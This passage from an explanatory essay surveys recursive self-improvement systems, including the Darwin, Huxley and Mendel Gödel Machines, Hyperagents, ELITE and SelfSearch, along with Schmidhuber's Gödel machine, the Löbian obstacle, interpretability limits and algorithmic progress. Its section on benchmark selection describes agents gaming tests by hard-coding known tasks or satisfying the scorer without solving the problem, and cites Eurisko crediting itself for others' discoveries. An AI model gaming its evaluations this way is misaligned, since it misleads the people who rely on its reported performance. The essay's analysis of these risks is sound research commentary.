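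Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. In one version, the original agent made every change, and later agents were tested but never edited anything. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the most direct evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine is strongly self-improving, because this version differed from the full system in whether the improved agents did the editing.

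The other version had no archive, and each new agent that could still edit code replaced the last. A bad change then made all later improvements harder. With the archive, the program could return to an older agent and try a different branch. Hall had similarly preferred a community to an individual because the group can keep looking when one member gets stuck.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

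The line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench result included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. An agent's current score can therefore be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. An agent may score well because of a feature that leaves little room for further gains, or score lower but have code that is easier to extend.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this mismatch. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues call an agent's potential to produce good descendants "clade-level metaproductivity". Ren and colleagues describe using this potential as a way to approximate the ideal of Schmidhuber's original, proof-based Gödel machine.

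To estimate this potential, the program pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the formulas. If the whole clade has solved S tasks and failed F, the central estimate is

(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

Suppose that agent A has solved 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants have solved 70 of 200, while agent B has solved 22 of 50 and its descendants 118 of 200. A's own score is higher, 60% against 44%, but the estimate for its clade is 101/252, or about 40%, while B's is 141/252, or about 56%. The program draws a random value around each estimate, with a wider spread where there are fewer results, and edits the agent with the highest draw. It will therefore usually edit B, but an agent with few results still has a chance of being chosen.

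The Huxley machine also allocates its tests differently, running one at a time instead of giving each new agent a full set of tasks. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than N^a, where N is the number of tests so far and a is a setting between 0 and 1. With a = 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow about 24 agents.

The estimate has two weaknesses. A new agent has no descendants, so the program must judge it by its own score, as before. Pooling also measures the descendants' average performance, so a clade with one excellent agent and many failures will get a low estimate, even though the best agent is the one that matters. The estimate helps the program choose which agent to edit, but does not affect how good the edit is.

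### Better evidence for each edit

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes the information the agent gets before it edits itself. In the earlier systems, each edit responded to one agent's attempt at one task, usually a failure. Such a failure may have many causes, including some specific to that task. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of comparison, both using test records already in the archive.

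One comparison is between the same agent's attempts at different tasks. If it fails two unrelated tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a general defect in its scaffold. The other comparison is between agents from different branches of the family tree that attempted the same task. If one succeeded, the one that failed can look for what the other did differently and add the idea to its own code. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the result as a graph rather than a tree, because a new agent can draw on more than one line of ancestors.

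Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. An editor looks at the evidence, lists the parts of the scaffold that might be at fault, and picks one to repair. Its chance of fixing a real fault is

p = s × (faulty parts on the list / all parts on the list)

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the editor has picked it. Suppose that a failed task depends on five parts, one of them faulty, and that s is 0.8. Then p is 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, including the faulty one, the list shrinks to two and p rises to 0.40. The editor is no more skilled than before, but it has fewer possibilities to consider.

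The calculation assumes that the two failures have the same cause. If they don't, the shorter list may leave out the real fault. Computer simulations by Liu and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the researchers chose the size of the advantage in advance. When they set it to zero, the Mendel machine did no better than the Huxley machine. The simulations therefore show that better diagnosis would help, but only experiments with real agents can show whether comparisons improve a language model's diagnosis.

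In those experiments, both machines started from the same agent, used the same small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had a budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel machine reached 93.2%. The Mendel machine reached 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between agents. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley machine's best agent 73.3% and the Mendel machine's 78.3%.

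The SWE-bench difference is three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to few independent runs. The Polyglot difference is more convincing, and the agents that evolved on Polyglot also scored differently on new benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with larger software projects, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The comparisons seem to have led to more generally useful changes.

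A better-informed proposal is a step towards deliberate redesign, since the agent now has some evidence about why it fails. But it was Liu and colleagues who improved the method, by designing comparisons that the Mendel machine cannot alter.

### Hyperagents and the editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar restriction. Its agents can change how they write code, but the step that reads the test logs and suggests what to change was written by people and stays fixed. The system also relies on its test tasks and its self-edits both being programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that if the test were writing poetry, a better score would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

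Hyperagents, which first appeared in March 2026, remove this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent was deliberately crude. It had a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, and it could see the results of earlier tests and how many rounds remained.

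On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it wrote reward functions, programs that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn from the scores. The agents practised by making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median result of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

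| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper decisions make the gain look larger than it was. The starting agent scored nothing because its answers were not in the required format, while random answers in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing AI reviewer scored 0.630. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a more informative comparison. Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant, so an improver that started from one sentence roughly matched one that people had adapted to the tasks.

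The best evidence that the meta agents got better at improving task agents comes from a transfer experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds and measured how much the score rose. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with a meta agent and task agent from the earlier runs. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task.

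Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit the transfer to features such as the memory and performance tracking that the meta agents had added to themselves. In one memory entry, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced, and that it planned to combine the two. According to a later entry, a change had gone too far and the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers. These notes are closer to an engineer's reasoning than to blind mutation, although it took a test to reveal the mistake.

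Transfer gave the system a head start but may not have raised its final level. When the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents from the earlier runs scored 0.640 on grading after 200 rounds, not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by those starting from scratch. Starting from a strong existing grader, the system improved only slightly, from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

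### What stays fixed

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as recursive only if the improver uses its gains to help produce its own next improvement. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, comparisons with versions in which the original agent made every change provide some evidence of this. The agents in the Huxley and Mendel machines also edit themselves, but comparisons between those two machines test the search and the evidence, not whether the agents became better editors.

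| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts and rules | The control loop, in practice |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Base model, test, choice of parents, the step that suggests changes |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Base model, test, choice of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Base model, test, choice of parents, methods of comparison |
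| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the procedure for making changes | Base model, test, choice of parents in the main experiments |

The base model may be the most important fixed part. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, while the Mendel machine's starting agent, which used a newer model, solved 68.3% on a subset of the same benchmark. That gap is larger than the 30 points the Darwin Gödel Machine gained in 80 rounds, though the two starting scaffolds may also have differed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model limits their system. They suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model, which would make each round require far more computation.

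### The limits of selection by benchmark

When a program picks the best of many agents, luck can inflate the winner's score even on a fair test. For example, if 80 agents each solve 40% of tasks in the long run and attempt 60 tasks, with chance affecting every attempt independently, the best of them will score about 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by giving its top agents more tasks. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly differed between the two. Luck could explain the drop, and so could changes that particularly suited those 50 tasks.

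An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test. It might include special cases for known tasks, or find an answer that satisfies the scoring program without solving the problem. Selection favors such a change as much as a real improvement and passes it on to later generations, and each extra round is another chance to find one. In an early example, a rule in Eurisko assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries. The agent need not intend to cheat, because selection keeps whatever scores well.

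Developers can make this harder by hiding some tasks and keeping the scoring program out of the agents' reach. To suggest changes, the Darwin Gödel Machine gave a language model the benchmark's private tests for a failed task, with an instruction to propose only general improvements. The agents never saw these tests while solving tasks, but details from them could still have influenced the changes. The strong transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot suggests that most of that agent's gains were real. Liu and colleagues withheld private tests and their results throughout. In Hyperagents, neither part of the agent had access to the final test tasks, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that agents could still game the training tasks.

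A fixed test also becomes less informative as agents improve. With a stronger base model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Mendel machine's Polyglot agent solved all but seven of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. These systems learn mainly from failures, so someone has to supply harder tasks for them to keep improving. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems could generate their own tasks as they improve. Such a system would no longer depend on people for new tests, but it would set part of the standard for judging its own changes.

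## Redesign based on proof or on reading the code

A benchmark can show that a changed agent does better on certain tasks, but not that the change will help elsewhere or make later changes better. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would have that assurance because it could rewrite any part of its own software only after proving that the rewrite was useful. In 2026, two research groups built agents that choose changes by reading code and records of earlier edits, without proofs or benchmark scores.

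### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. The searcher reasons from axioms, or statements that it takes as true. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory and how much time it costs
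- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher
- whatever its designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of probabilities
- the goal, in the form of a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

A program can contain a full description of itself without contradiction, since a program can print its own code. The machine can also read parts of its memory as it runs and add what it finds to the proof as a theorem.

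The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that running it would be worthwhile. The proof must end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

The time t lies slightly in the future, because the machine needs time to check the proof. If the proof passes, the rewriting program takes over and may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

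Schmidhuber shows that such a rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that its expected reward exceeds that of continuing to search, including the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would speed up the machine's present work but delete its proof searcher, for an expected total reward of 110. If keeping the old software has an expected total reward of 130, because it will probably find something better, the target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

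The rewrite is therefore the best choice given the goal, the axioms and the way the machine was already searching, but it may not be the best possible program. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being accurate, since a proof based on a wrong description of the environment is little evidence about the real one.

In an explanation for Serious Science, Schmidhuber asked what stops later rewrites from being harmful, since the target theorem seems to cover only the first rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher. In the original paper, he answers that a proof that the first rewrite is good must already take the later ones into account, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new software will go on to do, including its own rewrites.

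### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that earns a reward whenever it presses a lever, but whose initial software begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward. With simple axioms, the machine could easily prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. It would only have to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

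For less obvious rewrites, the search for a proof can take too long. Checking all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the required proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests programs that write proofs, and gives each program time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. If there are K possible instructions, a program of l instructions might get the probability K^(−l). He proves that if some program could find the required proof in f steps, the whole search would take at most a constant multiple of f.

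That constant is about 1 divided by the program's probability. For a program 20 instructions long, with ten possible instructions, it is 10^20. At a billion steps a second, the search could take more than 3,000 years even if the program needed only one step. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher first has to find the proof that justifies the replacement. Schmidhuber's design allows other initial searchers, so a machine could start with a much better one.

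A better proof searcher would not supply missing premises. Suppose a coding agent tries to prove that a new file viewer will help it fix more bugs. It would need axioms about how its base model responds to different displays of a file, and about the bugs people will ask it to fix. The weights determine the model's responses exactly, but nobody has a short theory of those responses that could support such a proof, or a complete description of future bugs.

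Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a further limit. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, it leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve software without proving that they have, and so did the Darwin Gödel Machine.

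A Gödel machine could also use tests. It could run an experiment, record the result as a theorem, and prove from its probability axioms that a rewrite now has the higher expected utility. The proof would be valid, but its conclusion would depend on assumptions in those axioms about how far test results carry over to new tasks. This makes the method closer to trial and error than the word "proof" suggests.

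### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written. It shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can take any program and always answer correctly whether it has that behaviour. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

To see why, suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program correctly sorts every list. For any program M, we could write a new program that first runs M and then sorts its input. The new program sorts lists only if M eventually stops. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing had already shown is impossible.

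The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program sorts lists, and programmers have done this many times. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years.

A self-modifying AI also doesn't need to be able to evaluate every program. It can discard every candidate that its checker can't verify, and it can write candidates in a form that makes them easy to verify. It may throw away some good designs, but it will not accept a bad one unless the axioms or the checker is wrong. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

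For AI, the bigger difficulty is specifying what to prove. Klein and colleagues had an exact specification of what seL4 should do, but nobody has a comparable one for "solves unfamiliar programming problems better". Without it, even a perfect theorem prover would have no definite statement to prove.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even with good axioms and unlimited time, a machine that must approve its successors by proof faces another problem, which Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

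Suppose that a parent AI takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more intelligent child that uses T and follows the same rule. The parent cannot foresee everything that the child will do, since it would then gain little by building it. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The child will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
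2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by examining the child's code. Step 2 is harder to establish, even though the parent relies on T for its own decisions. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. The parent can therefore establish step 2 for a particular action only if T can prove directly that the action is safe. To establish it for every action the child might consider, T would have to prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones.

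For example, "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

The parent can approve a child that uses T if the parent itself uses a stronger system, consisting of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. The child would then need to give its own child a system weaker than T. The systems would get weaker with each generation, which is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires.

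It is not clear how badly this affects a Gödel machine, which has to prove only that a rewrite is better than the alternative. Some comparisons raise no problem, such as the lever example, where the machine can work out directly what each option will lead to. Schmidhuber also thought it might be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and finding bad rewrites sooner would make matters worse. A general proof that a faster searcher is better would seem to need the premise that whatever the machine proves about its rewrites is true, which is the same kind of premise as step 2.

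Trusting successors too easily also causes trouble. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that simple approaches in one logical model fail in one of two ways. Some cannot justify even rewrites that are obviously safe, and others allow an agent to put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point might leave the job for later because it reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them presses it.

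### Replies to the obstacle

A system can avoid part of the problem by never rewriting its proof system or the program that checks proofs. The original checker would then check every generation's actions, so the parent would not have to rely on the child's judgement. However, an important part of the improver would stay fixed, like the benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

An agent could also reason with probabilities. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99% confident in its successor's judgement without proof that the successor is always right. This removes an obstacle to trust, but Armstrong did not show when such trust would be justified.

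*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to supply one. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat like tiles on a floor.

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Many agents would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads, so they would have a reason to rewrite themselves beforehand to make sure they pay. An updateless agent pays without needing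 to rewrite itself.

In the first theorem, the agent chooses its actions for all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

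The second theorem is about an agent that makes one choice at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance it chose red the first time, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red and misses the better outcome. It would then have a reason to modify itself. To prove that the agent has no such reason, Demski and colleagues assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way, and they call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

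Both theorems address whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions, not how it could find a better one. They also assume that the agent can always work out which option has the highest expected utility. Real agents cannot, and much of what they could gain from self-improvement would come from getting better at this. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the larger aim as reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the agent itself.

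An AI that accepts changes on good evidence rather than proof does not face the Löbian obstacle in this form. Yudkowsky was interested in proof because he was concerned that small risks would add up over a long series of rewrites. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, a million changes have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The obstacle is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about a self-improving AI, but it doesn't rule out self-improvement without one.

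### Choosing changes by reading the code

A developer who reviews a colleague's code can often see that a change fixes a real fault, without a formal proof or a benchmark. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether a coding agent could improve its own scaffold on this basis. Their system, ELITE (short for "Explore-then-Integrate"), goes through the following steps in each round:

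1. A language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each of which must address a definite limitation in the code.
2. The agent makes each change separately on a copy of itself, producing seven children.
3. A program removes children that fail basic checks, for example because the code doesn't compile or a tool doesn't load.
4. The agent reads a summary of every remaining child, chooses one to three to read in full, and looks for changes that work well together. It then writes the chosen changes afresh as one new version of itself.
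5. The new version replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of the main program. Otherwise the parent stays.

The checks establish only that an agent runs. No child agent attempts a benchmark task during the process, so the system cannot use benchmark scores to choose changes.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights did not change. The table shows each method's average scores over three full runs. The scores come from 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 50 from Polyglot and 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked.

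| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two systems on SWE-bench Pro, even though those systems had used the same 60 tasks to guide their search. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used, only ELITE improved by more than about a point. Although one task is worth two percentage points on these benchmarks, all three ELITE runs beat every run of the other two systems on both. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains had carried over much better in its original experiment.

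With a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, less than the 50.0% and 48.3% reached by the Darwin and Huxley machines. ELITE again did best on Verified and led on Polyglot by about three points. In a separate run with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model, ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, and raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%. The method's gains therefore do not come only from repairing a crude starting agent.

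Without the basic checks, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Reading the code was not enough by itself, because the agent made mistakes that only running the code revealed. Chen and colleagues similarly report in their survey that language models are largely unable to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that almost every recent system provides such feedback.

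### Whether inspection amounts to understanding

Some of ELITE's changes reflect a clear understanding of a local fault. In one round, a child changed the tool that runs commands to report the exit code, a number that shows whether a command failed. Another child changed the same tool to read long output continuously. Ren, Rong and colleagues later tested both versions on a command that printed 100,000 lines and ended with exit code 7. The first timed out, and the second returned every line but not the exit code. The version that ELITE built from the two children returned all the lines and the exit code.

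ELITE also corrected a child's work. The child had added a feature that looked for similar text when the exact text to replace was missing. In a later test, the feature changed "timeout_ms" when the instruction was to change "timeout_s", which would introduce a bug. ELITE kept the feature but restricted it to text that differed only in spaces at the ends of lines.

An engineer who understood the whole agent should also be able to predict which changes would improve its performance. ELITE was less successful at this. In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined in detail, the agent accepted five new versions in ten rounds, and two of them lowered its score on SWE-bench Pro. When the researchers instead tested all seven children in each round on 30 of the tasks and kept the best, the final score was 91.7%, compared with 85.6% for ELITE. Testing provided information that the agent had not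 found in the code. However, the test-based method did worse on the other benchmarks, and the researchers ran it only once.

ELITE's method is still deliberate redesign, because it keeps a change based on an argument about what the code does. But the redesigns are small. The instructions specify focused changes, "not a broad redesign or a tiny cosmetic edit".

In the same run, the first accepted version raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the four later ones together added only five points. An experienced programmer would recognise many of the faults, and the base model had presumably learned about them from human work. Once the scaffold follows known good practice, the agent may have to discover something new to improve much further. None of the experiments kept the original agent as the improver throughout, so they don't show whether ELITE's improved agents were better at improving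 themselves.

### Learning from earlier edits

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) did test this. Its agent also edits its own scaffold without seeing benchmark tasks or scores, but it learns from detailed records of its earlier attempts at self-modification. These records include failed edits and awkward searches through long files, which show where its tools are weak. Two lines of agents develop in parallel for ten rounds, and each can read the other's latest record. One line concentrates on new abilities and the other on changing approach when something goes wrong.

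With models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the first line's final agent solved 55.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, up from the starting agent's 43.8%. With DeepSeek V4 models, the score rose from 65.2% to 73.0%, and the search cost $4.03. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent from that search more time to reason, it solved 82.0% and tied with the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison.

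They then had the original agent make every edit, while the edited versions accumulated as before. On SWE-bench Verified, the two final agents averaged 74.6% with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek. In the full system, where each improved agent made the next edit, the averages were 76.2% and 86.7%. Higher scores for the full system are consistent with a strongly self-improving process, but the differences are only four and seven tasks out of 240 attempts. Yang and colleagues ran one search for each family of models, so chance could explain the differences.

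The records show more directly how self-editing can make an agent better at editing itself. In the sixth round, one GPT agent built a tool for reading the records of earlier edits. Its successor used the tool to find and copy a text-search feature from the other line, and later agents refined that feature. The final agents used the text-search tools on 8.6% of benchmark tasks with GPT and 23.6% with DeepSeek. They never used the record reader on these tasks, so it helped only with self-modification.

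### Readable code and unreadable weights

ELITE and SelfSearch can read what they change because they change only the scaffold. Most of what the base model can do, however, depends on its weights, which are numbers that no programmer wrote. The code that defines a neural network can be very short. In nanoGPT, a teaching project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the definition of GPT-2 takes about 300 lines, while the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights. That code is the same whether the weights come from months of training or are random.

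Interpretability research tries to explain what trained weights do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable approximation of the network and tracing which of its parts influenced an answer. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

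They also found that the model's description of its own method could be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. An AI that redesigned its arithmetic based on this description would be changing a procedure it did not use.

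Later models show some ability to observe their own internal states, but not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. An engineer would need to know far more than this to redesign a model.

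An AI could apply interpretability tools to a copy of itself instead of relying on introspection. It could use them as human researchers do, but analyse far more of the network than they have time for. But a good explanation of one answer isn't enough for a designer to change the weights safely. The same weights take part in many computations, so a change that improves one ability may damage others. This resembles Yudkowsky's codon problem, except that the designer does not have a list of everything that depends on the part being changed.

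An AI could also try to make its successors easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. For simple tasks, they isolated small circuits and explained how these worked. But they did not find a way to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size.

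### Understanding enough to build a successor

People have created every generation of language models without understanding most of what the weights do. They changed the architecture, the training data or the learning procedure, and training produced the new weights. An AI that knew how to build a better successor could do the same without understanding in detail how its own mind works. AI systems already do part of the work of developing new models at AI companies.

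Such understanding can predict large gains. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for how prediction error depends on the number of weights and the amount of training data. The formula implied that the largest models of the time were too big for the data they had received. The researchers therefore trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as their earlier model, Gopher, and learned from more than four times as much text. With about the same computation, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests. The formula gave the researchers reason to expect this before they trained Chinchilla, although they could not have explained its individual weights.

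Opaque weights therefore limit an AI's ability to read its own mind and edit it as if it were source code, which is close to Yudkowsky's original idea of a seed AI. They don't prevent an AI from redesigning the process that produces minds like its own, but that usually requires a training run, which takes much longer than editing a scaffold. Someone must also test the result, because a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used predicts a new model's average error well but not its particular abilities or faults.

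The AI would also find it hard to confirm that its successor shared its goals. In the parent and child example, the parent could at least read the child's code and see that it would act only on a proof of safety. If the child is a neural network, the code does not contain its rule for choosing actions, and the parent cannot reliably recover that rule from the weights. The argument for trusting the child then fails at its first step, before Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

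## Whether past AI progress came from redesigns or small changes

Human researchers have made most of the progress in language models so far, and they have tried both large redesigns and small changes. Their record gives some idea of what a self-modifying AI could gain from each. Researchers measure part of this progress as algorithmic progress, or reaching the same performance with less computation. For example, a new training method that reaches the same result as an older one with a tenth of the arithmetic operations gives a tenfold gain. The term covers changes to the architecture, the training procedure and the balance between model size and data, and some studies also include better data.

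### Removing inventions one at a time

In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible. They built a small version of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and swapped one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. Then they measured how much more computation each altered network needed to reach the same prediction error.

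Most parts made little difference. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range gave an 87% gain, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights during training) gave 67%. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 44%, and a newer activation function (the formula a layer applies to its numbers) gave 17%. The choice of learning rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

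The gains also overlapped. Based on the separate tests, four changes made since 2017 should together have given a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times, or 2.7 times by another measure. All the changes since the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, should have given a gain of 21.7 times but gave 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

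### Why some gains grow with scale

A gain of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000, but it comes from very small models. To see what happens as models grow, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted each kind to the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computation, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error falls as C increases. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

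Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the transformer reduces the computation needed to reach the same error. This factor grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it roughly doubles each time the computation increases tenfold. By this estimate, it was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

The other large gain came from rebalancing model size against data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional computation on bigger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. The mistake made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but more at larger ones.

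Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale:

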